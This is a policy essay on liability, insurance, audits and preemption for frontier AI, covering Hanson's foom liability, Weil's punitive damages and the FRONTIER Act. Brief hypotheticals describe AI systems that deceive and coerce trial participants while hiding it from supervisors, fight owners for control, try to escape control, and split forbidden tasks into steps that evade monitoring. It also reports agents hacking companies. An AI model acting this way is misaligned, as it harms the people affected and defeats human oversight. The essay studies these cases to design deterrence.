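A strictly liable developer would choose the basic safeguards. Under negligence law, a developer that expected courts to require the advanced ones would buy them, because that would cost it $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive safeguards, which are the best choice for society, the developer would be better off buying the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Negligence law helps somewhat, but it cannot make a company spend more on safety than the company expects to lose.

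### Hanson's foom liability

In a 2023 blog post called *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested charging developers for near misses. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many similar incidents that stopped short of one, such as an AI trying and failing to hide its plans, and that owners who had to pay heavily for these near misses would also work harder to prevent the disaster. He was less worried about such disasters than many people were, and wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk turned out to be low.

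His formula for the damages is

D = (M + H) × F^N.

The owner would pay (H + M) × F^N, where H is the harm the victims suffered and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to it. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, underwent a great change in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property, and that its owners monitored it negligently. Legislators would set M above zero and F above one. With the invented values M = $1 million and F = 2, an accident that did $2 million of harm would cost the owner $3 million if none of the conditions applied, $48 million if four did, and $768 million if all eight did.

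Hanson would make this liability strict and require insurance from anyone who might owe more in damages than they could pay. In a post also called *Foom liability*, one LessWrong user first saw the idea as close to a total ban on artificial general intelligence, but came to prefer it to a pause. The user suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

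Weil told Filan that Hanson had wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. But Weil thought the formula fairly arbitrary, because it gives every condition the same weight and treats each as either present or absent. A jury would still have to decide whether a system that had rewritten some of its own code was "self-improving".

### Weil's formula for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that after a small accident, courts charge the developer punitive damages based on the size of the catastrophic risk it had taken. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish or deter. Weil would use them to collect while the company can still pay, because nobody can collect damages after the catastrophe itself.

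He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. This shows that the system is misaligned, but its developer could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

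Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim's share of the punitive damages as

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the defendant to pay for, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it at the time of training or release. (It is unrelated to Hanson's N.)
- CP is the victim's own compensatory damages.
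- CT is the total expected harm that is small enough for the defendant to pay for.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this victim's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the smaller harms.

Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Then N is $2 billion. The participants' injuries total $10 million, so each victim's share, CP/CT, is 1/100. All the injuries had the same cause, so EP equals EA and

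S = $2 billion × 1/100 × 1 = $20 million.

The elasticity would be lower for an injury from an ordinary dosing error, because preventing dosing errors would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the injured participant would receive less.

The result depends heavily on the estimated probability.

| Chance of catastrophe | Total punitive damages | Per victim | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
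| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million | 20 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 |

Experts could easily disagree by this much. A large developer could pay the lowest award, but the highest would bankrupt a company with $10 billion, which is the problem the formula was meant to avoid.

The chance of the small accident also matters. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would have an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the catastrophic risk. Weil defines CT as *expected* harm, which would correct this. A 10% chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million, and the smaller CT would raise each award. But he also suggests that juries could instead estimate the harm the system actually did, which would keep the awards affordable and leave the developer paying for too little of the risk.

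### Whether courts could award such damages

An award of $20 million is 200 times the victim's compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of 145 times the compensation and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. If the award were limited to nine times their compensation, the participants would share $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

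The court has made exceptions. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Weil replies that a statute could warn companies of these damages in advance. He thinks that might answer much of the court's concern about fair notice, though no court has tested the argument.

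Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove. Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, since ordinary compensation can also be too low to deter a company that is merely careless. Two prominent scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, made a similar argument decades ago but did not persuade the courts. Weil told Filan that he did not expect to do better, and he is relying mainly on legislatures. The barrier may be lower in some cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that it had been unable to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages under existing law.

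Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have more information than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. Model evaluations could provide evidence of whether a system could have caused a particular catastrophe and how likely it was to do so.

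Weil's comparison with regulators is fair, but his proposal demands more precision than many regulations do. A regulator can require a $10 million test without deciding whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%, but a jury that chose 2% would award a hundred times as much as one that chose 0.02%. Jurors would also have to avoid hindsight. The accident may tell experts which dangers to investigate, but Weil does not want it to raise their estimate of the original risk. He told Filan that juries could be inaccurate as long as they were not biased in one direction. That is less reassuring when some awards would exceed what the company can pay, because awards that are too high would then not fully offset those that are too low.

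### When no small accident comes first

The punitive damages Weil proposes require a "warning shot", a small accident that reveals the larger danger. Weil acknowledges that there might not be one, since a very capable AI system might behave well until it could cause a catastrophe, and a terrorist might succeed at the first attempt. But he does not think warning shots are likely to be rare, because a system may pursue narrow goals regardless of whether anyone catches it, or may try to escape control and fail. He also points out that developers only have to expect that such an accident is likely for the damages to make them more careful. If they are careful enough, they may never have to pay any.

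A developer might instead prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk. Suppose it prevented 90 of the 100 injuries in the drug trial, but the system remained just as likely to cause a catastrophe. The ten remaining victims would share the same $2 billion, so the developer would save nothing in punitive damages. But if it also prevented or hid those ten injuries, it would save the entire $2 billion. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate warning shots. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This would focus the damages on relevant accidents, but it cannot help if nobody is injured or the injuries stay hidden.

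Using an economic model of liability for AI products, Chen and colleagues found that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents could improve social welfare by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy. But in their model, liability could not fully correct companies' incentives to do research aimed at reducing extreme risks, and rules that directly limited those risks could work better.

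### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants legislatures to make developers carry liability insurance, with coverage that rises with the dangerous capabilities a model has or may develop in training. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to cover the damages itself. This would help when a company's leaders underestimate the danger or expect no warning shots, because an insurer would have to agree to bear the risk. Harvard (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil presented compulsory insurance alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

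If the company with $10 billion had to carry $100 billion of insurance, an insurer that agreed with the 1% estimate would have to charge at least $1 billion. That is ten times what the company expected to pay in damages without insurance. The company would also pay before releasing the model rather than after a disaster. Halving the risk could save $500 million in premiums, but only if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful.

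Car insurers can set premiums using records of millions of accidents, but nobody has such data on AI catastrophes. Trout and colleagues add that any data would soon be out of date, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling about every four months. They recommend that insurers of AI agents instead rely on:

- tests of how the system performs under realistic conditions and under attack;
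- the system's autonomy, the data and tools it can use, and how closely people supervise it;
- the company's records of incidents and near misses, and its plans for responding to them;
- the authority and track record of the people who manage AI risk.

An insurer must also allow for many customers claiming at once. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business use, so a fault in one model could lead to thousands of claims. A fire insurer can spread its risk across many cities, but an AI insurer has few suppliers to spread its risk across. Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to have trouble pricing criminal misuse, which includes some of the worst dangers.

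Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, and several of the report's contributors work for other insurers, so they have an interest in a larger market. Even so, they think losses above roughly $50 billion would be almost uninsurable without government help, and that private insurers could just about manage losses in the low tens of billions.

### How insurers have treated AI risk

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of the AI agent risk that insurers carried as of March 2026 was in ordinary policies that did not mention AI. Insurers had not charged for this "silent" cover. Business spending on frontier AI had grown by more than 300% in 2025.

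The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. Several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

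A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but does not show how many customers have lost cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, with no state-approved product to replace the cover. Specialist insurers do sell separate policies for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. The $100 billion of cover in the earlier example is 2,000 times that amount.

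Insurers have been adding AI exclusions without having received many claims. In October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked companies, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date". He warned that sweeping exclusions could cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, but his concern is reasonable. If an AI agent contributes to a warehouse fire, the owner and the insurer could spend years arguing over whether an AI exclusion applies to a fire policy.

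If a government required $100 billion of cover today, developers probably could not buy it, and the requirement would act as a ban. Weil might accept that for a dangerous model. But insurers may also refuse because they lack data or capital, which is a poor reason to block a safe model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests requiring developers to join a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or another dedicated pool. Such an insurer could specialise in catastrophic AI risk, and its members would have a reason to monitor one another because they would share the losses. But five developers would each have to find $20 billion after a $100 billion disaster. They might also be reluctant to disclose safety problems to an insurer that their competitors partly owned.

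### The nuclear power model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers now cover about the first $500 million in damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is expected to deal with anything above that.

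In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed adapting this model for AI. Frontier developers would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. "Exclusive" means victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers, so each insurer would know which company's risk it was covering. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims. Trout also expected insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter safety rules, since they would pay for accidents.

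The strongest argument for copying Price-Anderson is compensation. Victims would have a reliable source of money and would not have to prove negligence against a bankrupt company. The government would probably have to help after a huge disaster anyway, so it might as well agree the terms in advance and charge for its support. Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear programme has earned the government a modest surplus.

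But a cap preserves the incentive problem that compulsory insurance is supposed to reduce. The two private layers would cover about 1.4% of a $1 trillion disaster, and the company responsible would pay only part of that. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a limit on liability does not limit the harm itself. For nuclear power, regulators can also require designs and procedures they know to be safe. Weil argues that nobody knows how to do this for highly capable AI, so developers should bear as much of the catastrophic risk as possible.

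The nuclear industry is also easier to insure collectively. The United States has more than 90 reactors to share the second layer but only a handful of frontier developers. Reactor accidents are also easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a criminal used a model, a stolen password and an old software flaw to shut down a power grid, the developer's insurer could argue that the model was only a minor cause.

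A legislature could copy the compulsory insurance and the industry pool without the cap. Insurers would not need the cap, because each policy already limits what they pay. The government could compensate victims for losses above the insured amount and then recover what it could from the developer. Investors could still lose their entire stake, and some would refuse to fund frontier models. But a developer would have more reason to avoid turning a $20 billion disaster into a $1 trillion one, as long as it still had assets to lose.

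## Combining audits with liability, and getting either enacted

A developer can use an audit report in court as evidence of reasonable care if the auditor found its precautions sound, but plaintiffs can use the report to show that the developer knew about a danger if the auditor warned of it before it caused an accident. Legislators can also link audits and liability by giving companies that pass an audit some protection from lawsuits. In the United States, both remedies face similar political obstacles, including a federal campaign to override state laws on AI.

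### How courts could use an audit

Suppose that in December 2028 an auditor tells a developer that its monitoring misses AI agents that split a forbidden task into small steps. Three months later an agent does this and wrecks another company's equipment. The victim would normally struggle to show what the developer should have done differently, but here the auditor has identified the precaution. The developer could hardly call the accident unforeseeable. If it had read the warning and done nothing, a court might find it reckless and add punitive damages.

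A favourable audit report protects the developer only on the questions the audit covered. An Illinois auditor who finds that a company followed its safety plan has not decided whether the plan was reasonable, so a jury could accept the auditor's finding and still find negligence. Obeying the law is not usually a complete defence, although van der Merwe and colleagues note that a legislature can make it one.

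Liability also gives developers more reason to follow safety rules. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a test that its published plan promised, but skipping it would raise the chance of a $2 billion accident by half a percentage point, adding $10 million in expected harm. If Illinois officials had a 20% chance of finding out and winning the maximum $1 million penalty, the company would expect to pay $200,000. Now suppose that victims of the accident would win 30% of the time, or 60% if they could show the jury that the company had broken its promise. That evidence would raise the expected cost of their claims from $3 million to $6 million, making it more expensive to skip the test than to run it.

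MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only each state's attorney general can enforce the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so victims cannot sue under them directly. A victim could still sue for ordinary negligence and cite the company's violation of the law. But if broken promises can be used against a company in court, it has a reason to promise less in its safety plan. A state that wants companies to write ambitious plans, and victims to be able to sue when companies break them, probably has to set minimum requirements for the plans.

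Audits can also preserve evidence that a victim would otherwise never find. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers and their auditors keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. The bill exempts these reports from freedom of information requests, but this exemption would not normally stop a court from ordering a developer to hand one over.

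### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if the company meets specified conditions. In its strongest form, it blocks a lawsuit completely. Under a weaker version, called a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed version for AI. A government commission would license private regulators, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, so the immunity would not have covered the 2026 incidents in which models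 broke into other companies' systems during tests.

One argument for this bargain is that it attracts companies to audits without a mandate. Another is that developers would know in advance how much care they owe. Under current law, they find out only after a jury has decided, and the jury may know little about AI. Ball adds that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. He compares this with a federal programme for people injured by vaccines, which delivers an estimated 85% of its money to them.

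Ball argues more broadly that AI is a platform technology like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks making developers liable for everything people do with machine intelligence would be equally impractical. The comparison works well for a model that helps someone write a convincing letter, but less well for one that gives expert help with a weapon, because the developer trained the model's answers and can train it to refuse, while a phone company does not compose what its customers say.

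### The danger of selling immunity for a weak audit

Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages for misuse of its model, and a $10 million safeguard would reduce that to $10 million. The developer would buy the safeguard. But if passing a $1 million audit made it immune from liability, it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard unless the auditor required it. Skipping the safeguard would save the company $10 million and expose the public to $30 million more in expected harm.

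So a safe harbour is only as good as the audit standard behind it. The standard for frontier AI is not yet detailed enough, and developers could shop around for the most lenient private regulator. Ball anticipates the second problem. If the government revoked a regulator's licence for negligence, every company it had certified would lose its protection, so companies have a reason to avoid lax regulators. But the same rule could make officials reluctant to revoke a licence. If a regulator oversaw three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, including any that had done nothing wrong.

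A rebuttable presumption would be less risky, but also less attractive to companies. A victim suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption of care changes little unless the law also requires stronger proof. Ball accepts that some companies might therefore decline to join.

Legislators have proposed several safe harbours, and two of the four versions below would have required no independent check at all.

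| Proposal | What the developer would do | What it would gain | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework, 2025 | Join a licensed private regulator | Immunity for misuse by others | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813, early version, 2025 | Have a state-approved body certify its model | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | Yes |
| RISE Act, US Senate, 2025 | Publish a model card and design specification | Immunity for errors when professionals use the system for clients | No |
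| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Publish safety and transparency reports | Protection from liability for the most severe harms | No |

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 with the support of Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. Legislators removed the defence before the bill became law.

Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Congress has not passed, professionals such as doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for their own judgement. There is some logic in this, because a doctor may be able to catch a mistaken diagnosis. But a published description of a model does not show that the model is safe, and a patient could be left with no claim if the doctor had reasonably relied on it.

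The Illinois bill applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published its reports would have been protected from liability unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Even if a company could never pay for such a disaster, the risk of losing everything it owns would give it a reason to prevent one, and the bill would have removed that incentive where it matters most. Ball suggests nearly the reverse as an option, with full immunity only below a limit such as $500 million in damage. Illinois legislators passed the audit law, SB 315, instead.

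The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed auditor immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except when the auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports a similar immunity in an earlier draft.

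One reason for such a shield is that an audit group with a few dozen employees could not pay for a catastrophe and probably could not insure against one. But a merely careless auditor would owe its victims nothing. Its main penalty would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the auditor had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Capping the auditor's liability, instead of shielding it from negligence claims, would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

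### Whether regulation or tort law should come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Rules can require precautions before anyone is hurt, and can address harms such as election interference, for which nobody has a clear claim to damages. Courts may take years to decide a case, and a fraud victim may never learn that AI was involved. But Van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep tort law as a supplement, because a regulator's rules can fall behind the technology and companies may find one agency easier to influence than many courts. They want legislatures to "proceed carefully" before letting compliance with regulations block a tort claim.

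Weil reverses the order in his 2024 reply. He contrasts AI with carbon emissions, which governments can tax because each tonne does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from. Nobody can calculate in advance how much risk a decision at an AI laboratory adds, but people can often trace an accident to a specific system afterwards. He also argues that if a precaution is clearly worth its cost, a fully liable developer would take it without being told to.

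That last claim holds only if developers expect to be caught and to have the money to pay. Weil concedes that liability would also work poorly if governments took over the laboratories or foreign intelligence agencies stole their models. It also could not reach some indirect harms. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and get closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its next system injures someone. No court would hold Meta responsible, so he thinks the government may need to regulate open releases directly.

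Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone knows what developers should do. Isolating a test computer and guarding model weights are known precautions, which a legislature can require and an auditor can check. Nobody knows of comparable precautions that would make a very capable model reliably safe, so Weil's case for strict liability is stronger there. The two sides are also closer on legislation than the titles of their articles suggest. Weil wants compulsory insurance, which he calls a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation, and van der Merwe's group thinks legislation could improve tort law. Neither side's argument supports a generous safe harbour from liability.

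### Competition with China

At Senator Hawley's hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not "fall behind China". Senator Rick Scott made a similar argument, according to Roll Call. Ball applies the same concern to the courts, arguing that "every month matters" in AI development and that one bad ruling could set American companies back by more than a month.

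This objection is reasonable against a licence that holds back a model until an agency approves it. It is much weaker against an annual compliance audit, which delays no release and costs a leading developer a tiny share of its revenue. China also requires its own companies to complete a security assessment before launching many public chatbots. Some audits could even help the United States stay ahead, because an auditor who finds that a company guards its weights poorly may prevent a foreign government from stealing them.

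Liability is harder to judge. A large award could slow an American company while a Chinese rival remained beyond the court's reach. But a developer whose model causes a disaster may lose customers and public support whether or not it pays damages. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that the country needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

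### Lobbying by and against the companies

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators may have learned from companies that understand the technology, or companies may have been able to block whatever they disliked. Both are probably true to some extent. The pattern helps explain why audits of a company's own plan passed before any minimum standard of safety.

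OpenAI's position shows how a company's preferences can shape the choice between audits and liability. It backed the Illinois liability shield in the spring of 2026, and MultiState reports that it also endorsed the shared approach of the three state frontier laws as the basis for a national standard, a strategy known as "reverse federalism". These positions are consistent if a company prefers predictable duties to unpredictable lawsuits. Audits can still be useful if companies prefer them, but legislators should be wary of granting immunity in exchange for them.

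*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a "$150 million war" over whether states may regulate AI. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A rival network co-founded by Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, aimed to raise $50 million. In June 2026 Carson's organisation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

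### Attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with federal law. Companies want this because complying with 50 sets of rules is expensive. Critics worry that Congress will remove the state rules without replacing them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December after a bipartisan coalition opposed it.

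President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week later, on 11 December 2025. Because a president cannot repeal a state law by order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Despite the order, California's frontier law took effect three weeks later, New York amended its own in 2026, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement.

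The December order also called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that under these, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The White House also recommended that states not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. If Congress adopted that literally, hospitals might lose a claim against the developer of a model that a criminal had used to destroy their records.

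In early June Trump signed another order, which set up reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Developers can decline these reviews, whereas President Biden's 2023 order had required them to report test results. The reviews may still give officials early warning that a model can find security flaws, but only if the companies with the most worrying models take part.

### The House bill

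Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

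Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

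The sponsors revised the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard in place of a "patchwork" of state rules. The new version would override state requirements only on public disclosure, independent auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk, but the section on state law has no expiry date.

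| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit requirement | Overridden for three years | Probably overridden, with no end date |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Overridden for three years | Probably kept, unless the disclosure concerns catastrophic risk |
| Ordinary negligence law | Probably kept | Kept |
| A new statute making only frontier developers strictly liable | Uncertain, since a court might say it regulates development | Probably kept, because it is not about any of the three subjects |

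The bill bars states from enforcing rules that impose "new" obligations, which leaves some doubt about laws already in force. It more clearly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so a victim could still sue for negligence. The federal audits might produce better evidence for that claim.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would override the Illinois audit and replace it with a more demanding one. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This second requirement is much closer to a safety audit than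 anything in Illinois law, though two auditors could weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of disaster very differently.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days on a full finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

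The bill's coverage is less flexible. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. Several of 2026's leading models were trained with fewer operations. Because the ban on state incident-reporting rules refers to "an AI model" rather than a frontier model, it might also prevent a state from requiring reports about models that the federal duties don't cover.

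Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. However, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption of state law and called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire in January unless Congress passes it.

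### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products. The senators had not published a text, so the details came from Senate aides and others close to the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, companies would have to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators discussed another option that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US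 Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The phrase "duty of care" comes from negligence law, but here the government could enforce the duty before anyone was harmed. Without a text, nobody outside the talks knew whether victims could also sue for a breach, or whether the bill would override their existing claims under state tort law. The bill could therefore either strengthen liability or replace it with supervision by a single official.

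The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the bill as the most likely route to a law that year, though a difficult one. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections, and none appears to have taken place by early December.

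### The "morally binding" commitments

On the day that news appeared, AI executives met privately with President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson and signed safety commitments. Trump called them "morally binding", but Congress has not given them any legal force. According to Roll Call, the document holds each company responsible for developing its technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should put in place.

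The commitments of July 2023 were voluntary too, but they named particular dangers to test for before release. A specific promise is easier to check than a general promise to have controls, and the Federal Trade Commission can more easily treat it as deceptive if a company breaks it. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at Hawley's hearing the next day, said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "just empty declarations".
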